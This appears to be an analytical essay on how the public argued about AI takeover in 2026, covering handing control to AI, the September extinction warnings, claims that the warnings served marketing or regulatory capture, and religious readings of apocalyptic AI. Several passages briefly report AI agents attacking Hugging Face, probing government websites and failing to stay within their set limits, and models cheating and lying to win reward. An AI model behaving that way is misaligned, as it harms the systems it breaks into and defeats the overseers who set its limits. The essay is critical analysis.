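The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that superintelligent machines would enslave us and thought it much more likely that we would overestimate our tools and give them authority "far beyond their competence". *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024) quotes this warning from his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. A tractor replaces a farmer's muscles, but a diagnostic program can replace a doctor's understanding. If medical schools then stop teaching diagnosis, there may be nobody to step in when the program fails.

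Dennett's story works with even less capable AI than the gradual one. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI really does outperform people, because otherwise competition wouldn't favour it, whereas Dennett assumes only that people believe it does. AI systems have become far more capable since he wrote, but that may make people more likely to trust them with tasks they still do badly. The mistake he describes is also easier to reverse, as long as the failures are visible and enough people remember how to do the work.

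Dennett wanted people to ridicule needlessly human touches in software, such as perky voices. He wanted the law to make advertisers list a program's known gaps, as drug companies list side effects, and to jail the makers of systems that hide their shortcomings. These measures would help people judge a machine's competence, but they would do little about a machine that took over the work because it was competent.

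### Handing over on purpose

In autumn 2026 people began to argue about "handoverism", the view that humanity should deliberately give up control to AI. *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) takes its definition from Scott Alexander's essay "Against Against Handover", which distinguishes handoverism from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think that well-designed AI in positions of control might serve those interests best, a view Alexander finds plausible.

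It's hard to tell how many people agree. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo, whose essay Parekh also describes, estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. She bases this on conversations, not a survey. The views she describes include resignation as well as enthusiasm, so her estimate may include people who expect a handover but dread it rather than advocate it. Teslo herself thinks the promised utopia looks more like a dystopia.

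*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers one reason the more extreme doctrine might spread. Thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and believing that our replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. This may explain some people's enthusiasm, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. It also applies less well to handoverists, who still put humans first.

AI companies began arguing over this in late November. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* relays the report and Anthropic's denial. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, had already written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Competitors were privately concerned that talk of ceding control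 would increase political opposition, so they had a commercial reason to distance themselves from the idea, whatever they thought of it.

Amodei rejected the claim about his views at length, as NDTV Profit reports in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He wrote that people have always defended autocracy as faster or wiser than democracy, and that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". Like Sparrow, he thinks good decisions can't make up for the loss of self-government. He also distinguished governing from more ordinary automation, such as AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug.

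Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this line would hold. A minister who asks an AI to draft one bill has delegated a task, but if AI systems eventually draft every bill, brief every member and summarise every public consultation, parliament will have delegated much more without anyone voting to do so. Parekh hopes to avoid a handover by having billions of AI systems work for eight billion people instead of putting one or two in charge. But gradual disempowerment starts from much the same arrangement and never requires a central ruler.

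In his newsletter post *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes how many people have come out against a handover, but warns that opposing it "is not a plan". He expects strong pressure to hand over control once superintelligence exists, and thinks all the known alternatives will look even worse by then. He sees this as a reason not to build it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions, taxing the revenue it generates and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries that give up the profits of automation may fall behind those that don't.

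## The extinction warnings of September 2026: who tells the story and who gains

In the autumn before the quarrel over handing authority to AI, people inside the AI companies warned the public that their own products might kill everyone. They said little about how this would happen, but within a week of the first warning the heads of rival companies, the American president and the Chinese government had all responded, and critics were asking who stood to gain.

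### One resignation and the replies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate, though not fake, because researchers who see the danger keep going for fear that a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

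Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied the next day that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for a superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei had two reasons: AI was now speeding up the development of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers.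 His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wasn't asking anyone to stop training models. In January he had complained that much talk of AI doom was "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", though SiliconANGLE (2026) also quotes him as saying that the danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

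Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed and promised the same access for evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new abilities from the public.

Governments were less receptive. President Donald Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called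 predictions of armageddon irresponsible. These three had interests too. Trump wanted America to keep its lead, China was behind, and a slowdown would have hurt Nvidia's chip sales.

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House. The Associated Press reported that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, had signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by ignoring it.

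Much of this had happened before. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and so did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The heads of competing companies could easily sign the statement because it accused nobody and proposed no particular measure. Two months earlier, Musk and others had signed an open letter demanding a moratorium on more powerful systems, but the companies carried on. Amodei now says that a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from such weak ones. September 2026 was different because an insider named two companies and accused them of recklessness, and the head of one of them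 largely agreed.

### Christiano's lectures in Toronto

In November, Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay described civilisation ending with a whimper and then a bang, gave three public lectures in Toronto. He told his audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and some real risk within six to eighteen months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

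Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argue that training rewards models for high scores, that models increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Christiano says AI has already transformed research in mathematics, and he expects it to do the same for AI research within a year or two. That could lead to billions of agents better than the best humans at almost everything. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for full control.

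Christiano has given several probabilities, which are easy to mistake for a single rising estimate.

- In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 percent, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026).
- In Toronto he said that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, a takeover would be something like a coin flip. This figure assumes that nobody holds back, and it has no date.
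- In an interview that month, as Zvi (2026) recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the host summed up his view as a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. That is a claim about what AI could do, not about what it would do.

Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano has no quantitative model behind such numbers. They are his judgements after more than ten years of thinking about the subject, and they can't be checked the way a weather forecaster's record can. Hinton found the lectures terrifying and said he would repeat their message to a group of government leaders.

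Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, ran safety work at the US government's AI agency until 2026, and leads a research nonprofit. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee. He says he speaks only for himself. He wants companies to slow down now, until their security and oversight are good enough that they would be able to stop when it matters most.

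### Does fear sell AI?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts a company's claims about how powerful its technology is, but is alarmed by them instead of excited. Richard Seymour applies the idea to Coxon and Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He doesn't doubt that both men believe what they say, but he argues that a machine able to end the world also looks worth an enormous share of society's money, and that the danger gives conscientious people a reason to build it before somebody worse does.

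Other critics make similar points. Marx (2026) says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue agents attract press and impress investors. Parmy Olson, in her Straits Times column *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, recalls that OpenAI held back its model GPT-2 in 2019 because it was too dangerous. OpenAI later released it, and the main result was more curiosity about what the company was building. She adds that, according to research going back to the 1940s, admitting a weakness can make a seller more persuasive, especially to a sceptical audience.

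Coxon anticipated the charge that his warning was marketing, writing in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt." The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some of your work emails. He thinks the warnings can express alarm and still help to sell AI, whether or not the people who give them intend it.

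Serazio is right that the two are compatible, so Coxon's denial settles only what Coxon intended. Whether the warnings sell anything is a separate question. Good evidence would be customers who chose a product because it sounded dangerous, investors who offered more after a warning, or company documents showing that the effect was planned. The critics rely mostly on incentives and timing instead.

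Serazio's own research suggests that companies don't use fear to sell AI to ordinary customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so the companies apparently promise these customers an easier life. He also describes AI as deeply unpopular, and telling people that a product may kill them seems unlikely to make it more popular. If fear does help sell AI, it is more likely to work on investors and governments.

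Investors left a better trail, because Anthropic sold shares to the public ten weeks after Coxon resigned. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports how prospective buyers' estimates of the company's value changed:

| When | Estimated value | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | up to $2 trillion | A month of extinction warnings |
| Later in October | $1.4–1.5 trillion | A company briefing on its finances |
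| After 5 November | $1.2–1.3 trillion | A 6.4 percent fall in the Nasdaq 100 index |
| 18–19 November | about $1.5 trillion | The sale itself |

The estimates fell after news about accounts and markets, as they would if investors were valuing a business rather than the prospect of an apocalypse. The business results were also reason enough to buy. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 1,300 percent more than a year earlier, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The warnings may still have helped push the October figure so high, but this can't be tested because nobody can rerun the sale without them.

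Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than people could oversee it. This is poor evidence either way, because a company that sells shares in America must disclose serious risks whether or not they make its product look good.

### What the companies gained and what they gave up

The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it. Amodei and his co-founders together own about 10 percent of Anthropic, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) values their stakes at nearly $150 billion at the offer price. They also sold more than 23 million of their own shares, worth about $1.9 billion at $83 each. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had already sent regulators a confidential draft of its filing when people were discussing Amodei's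 essay. So he was asking the industry to slow down while preparing to sell shares in one of its fastest-growing companies.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that the company will also put 5 percent of its shares, worth some $75 billion at the offer price, into a fund for public benefit. These commitments weaken the idea that the founders spread fear to get rich, though they have yet to fulfil their pledge and the fund remains inside the company. People may also care more about influence or a place in history than about money, and a successful share sale helps with those too.

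The timing supports more than one interpretation. If investors had expected a real slowdown, they should have paid less for a company whose growth depends on releasing better models. The strong demand suggests that they either didn't expect one or thought it would protect the leading companies. If they didn't expect one, a chief executive risked little by calling for restraint.

A company's self-imposed restraint is better evidence of sincerity, because the company gives something up. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a post in which Amodei says Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed government websites. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra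 because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its set limits in tests.

Withholding a flagship product makes little sense as advertising unless the public soon gets something similar. GPT-2 is the critics' best example of this, and Olson suspects that Anthropic's decision to show its Mythos model only to selected companies worked the same way. She concedes that outsiders couldn't judge Mythos without access to it. The pauses show that these companies will slow down somewhat when a danger is immediate and embarrassing. They don't show that anybody at OpenAI expects extinction, because a company whose agents have just broken into another business has ordinary reasons to pause and investigate, including lawsuits and customers who want software that stays within the systems where they put it.

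### Rules that suit the biggest companies

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by an industry to suit itself, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a recurring pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then laws that entrench established firms. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* applies this to pacing, arguing that only rich companies could afford to comply and that the plan would stifle start-ups and perhaps the free models that compete with Anthropic's. Some AI enthusiasts also see Coxon's resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win such rules. Coxon says he decided alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people, some of whom work at nonprofits with funders close to the effective altruism movement, quickly spread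 his message, which is coordination of a sort but also normal for campaigners who receive good news.

We would expect a company seeking regulatory capture to support laws that burden small competitors, override stricter local rules and limit its own liability. Anthropic's record fits this poorly. It backed transparency bills in California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315), according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In 2026 it proposed federal rules under which a government agency could block a dangerous model. The rules would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt most start-ups but cover Anthropic, which exceeds the thresholds many times over.

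The threshold doesn't remove the problem completely, because the rules would start to apply just when a rival became big enough to compete seriously. If audits and reports cost every covered company $30 million a year, a challenger with revenue of $600 million would spend 5 percent of its revenue on them, while Anthropic, at its early 2026 revenue rate, would spend about 0.1 percent.

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, is a useful test of whether a company is seeking comfortable regulation. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) examined how Congress had handled new technologies over the past century. It found that Congress is most likely to regulate when supporters of regulation can make a deal with companies that fear many different state rules more than one federal rule. A company seeking comfortable regulation would therefore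 usually want a single national law that stops states from setting stricter rules. *preemption explained*, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues for federal leadership on behalf of start-ups, which can't afford large legal teams. The firm owns stakes in many start-ups.

Amodei asks for nearly the opposite. In his second essay on pacing, published at the end of November, he says a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as also insisting that obeying the law "should not protect AI companies from liability". OpenAI has been less supportive of state rules. In August 2024, a year after Altman signed the extinction statement, it opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, and said that such rules should come from the federal government.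 Its opposition is hard to reconcile with a simple story in which the companies talk about extinction to get regulated, but it fits the pattern Fu and Phillips-Robins describe.

A better case for capture rests on the speed limit that Amodei's second essay proposes for AI that improves itself. If every company must improve at the same capped rate, whoever is ahead when the cap takes effect is likely to stay ahead, and Alberto thinks two companies already dominate. Amodei himself presents this as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to restrict chip exports to China and stop rivals from copying leading models by training on their output.

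An agreement among competitors to hold back their products is also what antitrust law exists to prevent. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination would need the government's help, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) soon advised companies on the legal danger. "Cartel" is a fair description of one effect the plan could have. But fishing quotas also protect the existing fleet, and they may still be what keeps the fish from dying out. Whether the speed limit is worth the harm to competition depends on how dangerous fast progress is, which can't be judged from the companies' profits.

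The American Conservative also objects to the proposed evaluators. METR, which Amodei names as a suitable evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. According to the magazine, part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. These ties are a good reason to want evaluators whom the government chooses and pays. But a critic would have to find evaluators treating Anthropic more gently than its rivals to show that the ties had corrupted anyone's judgement. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack can't settle this, since the company under scrutiny was OpenAI. Zvi's more immediate complaint is that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given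 them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Who counts as an expert

In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball finds it strange that a junior researcher's posts set off a worldwide debate when Nick Bostrom and others had been giving the same warning for years. He thinks journalists assumed that people who build the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The linguist Emily Bender complains about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says the industry's enthusiasts and doomsayers both get a respectful hearing, while other critics are put in a "sceptics box".

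The people giving the warnings are experts on only part of what they claim. Coxon is a good witness to how fast models improve and to what his colleagues say in private, and he describes his resignation post as saying in public what researchers tell one another. But a prediction of extinction also depends on how armies guard their equipment, how diseases spread and how quickly factories can multiply, which people don't learn from working on pretraining. Hubinger's 10 percent estimate depends on several such questions as well as the one he studies professionally. Steckler, who commanded helicopters, and the RAND researchers, who studied pandemics and nuclear war, presumably know more about these subjects than Hubinger does, and they were more sceptical.

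The insiders could still be right, and Ball's preferred experts have limits too. They are scientists who study the mind, and he reports that very few of them share Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious. They are probably right, but AI could take over without being conscious, as the dispute between Bostrom and Searle showed.

A researcher could test whether journalists shut other experts out by listing whom news programmes interviewed that month and for how long. Bender and Ball offer examples instead of a count, and there are also counterexamples. Jacobin, Fortune and Prospect all featured critics, and the news site Zeteo paired Marx's essay with one by Nate Soares, who thinks the threat is real. Magazine essays reach fewer people than the evening news, though, so Bender could be right about who gets the larger audience.

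### Turning a company into a prophecy

Other critics think takeover stories hide who has power now. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has long argued that modern AI is a product of the data, computing power and money that a few large companies control. Shoshana Zuboff wrote in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that technology leaders describe their plans as inevitable to conceal that they are choices. Both arguments suggest that people should ask what AI's owners want instead of what AI will want, and neither depends on what a superintelligence might do.

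O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of extinction turns questions about the accountability of companies into puzzles about controlling an imaginary mind. He says it also casts the people who build AI as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that, conveniently for them, requires huge investment, little regulation and a small group in charge. "When tech leaders say we can't stop progress," he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us."

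His best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board, whose duty was to humanity rather than shareholders, dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and board members were leaving. OpenAI's staff had joined a company that talked about saving the world, but its business interests prevailed when its unusual governance got in their way. This shows that talk of existential risk didn't restrain the company, but not that the talk hid anything, since the press covered the struggle widely.

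O'Sullivan also notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI put its strictest requirements on future models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and that Britain set up a taskforce for extreme risks, while rules on how companies monitor their workers lagged behind. But those requirements applied to the largest companies and made them share information with the government, so they were a poor way to hide corporate power, if that was the aim.

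The warnings of September 2026 fit O'Sullivan's account even less well. Coxon complained that two companies were making a decision that belonged to everybody. Amodei, who has more reason to want that power, writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. O'Sullivan could reply that Amodei still assumes somebody will build it and that Anthropic should be among the builders. Amodei does reject a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because an authoritarian state might build the technology first. In his essay, he writes much more about how companies should develop superintelligence than about whether they should.

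Fear of AI takeover is also compatible with fear of corporate power. Anyone who shares Kokotajlo's worry about a tiny group ruling through AI has an extra reason to ask who owns it.

### Warning so that rivals can slow down together

The people giving the warnings explain their aims differently. They think each company is trapped, because if it stopped alone, a less careful competitor would take the lead. Christiano, Coxon and Amodei want to change that by persuading enough people that everyone must slow down together.

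A small example shows how the trap works. Suppose that two companies each decide whether to race or slow down. Each earns 5 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns 1. Every company that races also adds to the danger, which costs each of them *L*. One company's results are then:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 5 | 1 − *L* |
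| Company races | 8 − *L* | 4 − 2*L* |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns 3 more by racing but loses *L*. If *L* is 2, both companies race and end up with 0, although they could have had 5 each by slowing down. If *L* is 4, each does better by slowing down, even if the other races.

A warning can therefore work either by convincing companies that *L* is above 3, in which case no treaty is needed, or by convincing voters and governments to enforce an agreement while *L* is still below 3. The second is more important in practice, because *L* is only the part of the danger that one more company adds. An executive may think extinction quite likely and still race if he believes somebody else will build the same thing anyway.

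This belief explains how the people giving the warnings can be sincere and still race to build something they expect might kill them. But it is also a very convenient belief for a company, and a company that used fear purely as marketing would also race while calling for rules. We therefore can't tell from that behavior whether a company's warnings are sincere.

The warnings produced some coordination, but so far they have changed what executives say more than how fast their companies build AI. Within days OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, and within three weeks six companies had signed the White House accord. None of these commitments is binding, and Trump and Beijing both rejected the slowdown itself. In Toronto, Christiano saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years.

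### Warners with little to sell

Many takeover warnings come from people with nothing to advertise, which suggests that the warnings are not only advertising. Hinton left Google in 2023 partly so that he could talk about the dangers more freely. Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, left for METR in August 2026 and wrote that "we may not survive this". Coxon left the industry, and a headline in Zvi's *AI #195* says he has pledged to donate his equity. Soares runs a nonprofit research institute and has no AI model to sell. The title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is unlikely to help a company promote its shares. He defends the book in Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*.

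These people have their own interests. Soares has a bestselling book, his institute depends on donors who share his fears, and anyone who has warned of disaster for ten years would find it awkward to be wrong. But none of them profits when Anthropic's valuation rises. The warning is also older than the companies. Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, before Anthropic existed, and Seymour himself notes that OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of Google's AI. So marketing can't explain where the story came from, though it may help to explain why it spread and why investors listened.

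Several of the proposed functions can operate at once. A sincere warning can raise a share price, and a speed limit can both reduce danger and protect the leaders. Television producers can favour insiders without anybody at Anthropic planning it. Other functions are harder to combine. The same warning can't serve equally well to attract investors and to bring about protective rules. A company that wants fear to attract investors is better off if no law follows, because a strict law would slow its growth, whereas a company that wants protective rules needs the law to pass.

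Nobody has measured whether the warnings raised demand for AI or for shares in it, and nobody outside the companies knows how much their executives thought about that effect. The charge of regulatory capture may become easier to judge if Congress takes up a bill. Amodei has said publicly that a federal law should let states go further and should not shield companies from lawsuits, and observers could then compare that position with what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for.

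## The religious reading: takeover as apocalypse

In January 2026, Dario Amodei complained that much talk of AI doom sounded like religion. Scholars of religion had by then been studying the resemblance for almost twenty years. Apocalyptic framing means presenting AI as something that will end the world or humanity, often with salvation as the alternative. The best-known early study of this framing examined authors who looked forward to machines taking over.

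### Geraci on Moravec and Kurzweil

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, took as his main examples two popular science writers, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) argued that they gave scientific authority to the hopes of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. He drew directly on ancient texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, as Geraci and Robinson explain. In 2008 he named three main features of apocalyptic thought: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. His 2010 book of the same name added a dualistic view of the world and listed it first.

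| Feature | Ancient texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Good and evil are at war, and the division runs through everything, including soul and body | The mind is what matters and the body holds it back. Moravec describes humans as half biology and half culture |
| Alienation | The faithful suffer because evil rules | Moravec regrets that most of what a mind learns dies with its body. Kurzweil calls our present bodies "version 1.0" and complains that they are frail |
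| A new world | God replaces this world with a perfect kingdom | In Moravec's *Robot*, machine intelligence spreads through space and turns matter into computation. Kurzweil's last stage of history is the universe waking up |
| Purified bodies | The righteous receive glorified, angelic bodies | In Moravec's *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon copies a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer. The old body dies and the patient wakes in a new one |

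The last row is a closer match than the others. In the ancient texts, evil is an enemy with a will of its own, and people have to take sides. A book extract in ThePrint quotes a description of apocalyptic thought as dividing "children of light from children of darkness". Moravec and Kurzweil describe no such enemy, only bodies that wear out, and nobody in their future faces a last judgement.

The alienation also differs in kind. The same extract traces the apocalyptic texts to the periods when Greeks and then Romans ruled Israel, so their first readers were a conquered people. Moravec and Kurzweil were successful engineers who objected to ageing and death. Most people object to both, so alienation defined this broadly is too easy to find.

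The two new worlds also have different causes. God brings about the ancient one, while Kurzweil expects his because computing has become steadily cheaper for decades. He may be wrong to assume the trend will continue, but anyone can check the figures. Even the purified bodies match less closely than they seem to, since Christians traditionally hope for the resurrection of the body, whereas Moravec is happy to do without one. Geraci and Robinson mention that the theologian Noreen Herzfeld found the advocates of such a future at odds with most of Christianity's promises. So Geraci overstates the case when he calls the two sets of promises "almost identical" (quoted in Berliner Gazette's *Artificial Revelations*).

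The biggest difference for takeover stories is the ending. Moravec opens *Mind Children* with a world in which our artificial offspring have displaced the human race. He welcomes this because he regards the machines as our children and expects some of us to join them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe much the same displacement as the death of everyone. Their story lacks two of Geraci's four features, a better world and new bodies, and nobody in it is saved. It shares its catastrophe with Revelation, but catastrophe isn't on Geraci's list. *AI 2027* is somewhat closer to the ancient pattern because its second ending is more hopeful.

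### Singler: hope, despair and a banned thought experiment

The anthropologist Beth Singler compared people who hoped for a technological transformation with people who feared one. Her example of what she calls existential hope was a two-day conference in Britain, where about sixty people, mostly young men studying philosophy or science, discussed how technology might end suffering and death. One speaker wanted to redesign human beings to be happier from birth. Singler thought the group's search for an ultimate rule of ethics sounded like talk about God, but the participants strongly denied it when she said so.

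Her example of existential despair came from LessWrong, the online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had heard of it but hadn't helped to build it, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. Reading the argument would then put you in danger, so people named it Roko's Basilisk, after the monster whose look kills. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Several members recognised the idea from Sunday school, though in a 2016 survey of the community, 84 percent of those who answered the question held no religious beliefs.

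Singler explains the fear by adapting the anthropologist Mary Douglas's description of dirt as matter out of place. She suggests that people become anxious when they perceive a *mind* out of place, in a machine where they didn't expect one. She also found that hope and despair were less opposed than they look. The optimists at the conference were unhappy with the world as it is, and people in both groups felt they had to act, for instance by changing careers, giving money or working on AI safety.

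This is good evidence that atheists can think in patterns they would recognise from religion. It is weaker evidence about takeover warnings in general. Singler watched one small conference and mostly read the forum without taking part. Roko's Basilisk is also an odd example of a warning, because it gives people a reason to *build* the machine, whereas Yudkowsky wants them to stop. He also wrote at the time that he hoped the argument was false.

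### The "AI prophets"

In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) study public figures who speak about AI's future, beginning with people who were often in the international press in 2023. They read posts, books, interviews and news reports as biblical scholars read scripture, looking closely at wording and imagery. Their "AI prophets" include Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yudkowsky and Yuval Noah Harari.

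Lagerkvist and colleagues conclude that these speakers reuse habits of the Hebrew prophets, mostly without noticing, following an inherited template they call prophetic memory. Like the prophets, the speakers appear in a time of crisis, claim to understand what is coming, and offer both doom and a way out. Harari, for example, warns that AI could put out "the light of consciousness itself". Lagerkvist and colleagues compare this to a passage in which Jeremiah looks at the heavens and finds no light, as if God's first act of creation had been undone. They add that a prophet of doom was also a reason for hope in ancient Israel, because God would hardly send a warning if it were too late.

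The comparison with Jeremiah is illuminating, but some of the other evidence is thin. They count Altman's talk of what "we'll see in the coming years" as a prophetic habit, though sales managers and weather forecasters talk the same way. They admit that this sounds commonplace and answer that the speaker is what matters, but then the phrase itself is not evidence of prophecy. They also searched for material that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse" and "end times", so they were bound to find apocalyptic language, and they had no comparison group of, say, economists or climate scientists.

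It is also hard to see what would count against their thesis. Harari denies being a prophet, and they reply that the prophet Amos denied it too. If both claiming the role and refusing it make someone a prophet, we learn little about Harari by calling him one.

Lagerkvist and colleagues leave open whether the prophecies are false. They list three biblical tests for a false prophet: he speaks for the wrong god, the right god never sent him, or what he predicts doesn't happen. Only the third helps with AI, and they conclude that we will have to wait and see. Even that test has an exception in the Bible, because a warning that works can look like a mistake afterwards. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people change their ways, and God spares the city.

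### Does sounding like Revelation make a warning false?

Some writers treat the resemblance between AI stories and religious prophecy as a reason to doubt the AI stories. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same six stages in both: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuer is the researcher who works out how to make a superintelligence share human values. Thelot infers from these similarities that the warnings should matter less to policymakers and are more interesting as signs of "repressed ancient anxieties". Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, is more careful but leans the same way. He writes that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, which gives us reason to doubt the latest ones, though he notes that Moravec and Kurzweil can point to real technical achievements.

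Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who works out the date of the end from scripture, but a weaker reason to distrust someone who argues from how a machine behaves in tests, because the failures on the list mostly came from other methods. Any such list will also contain only failures, however well founded some of the predictions were, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

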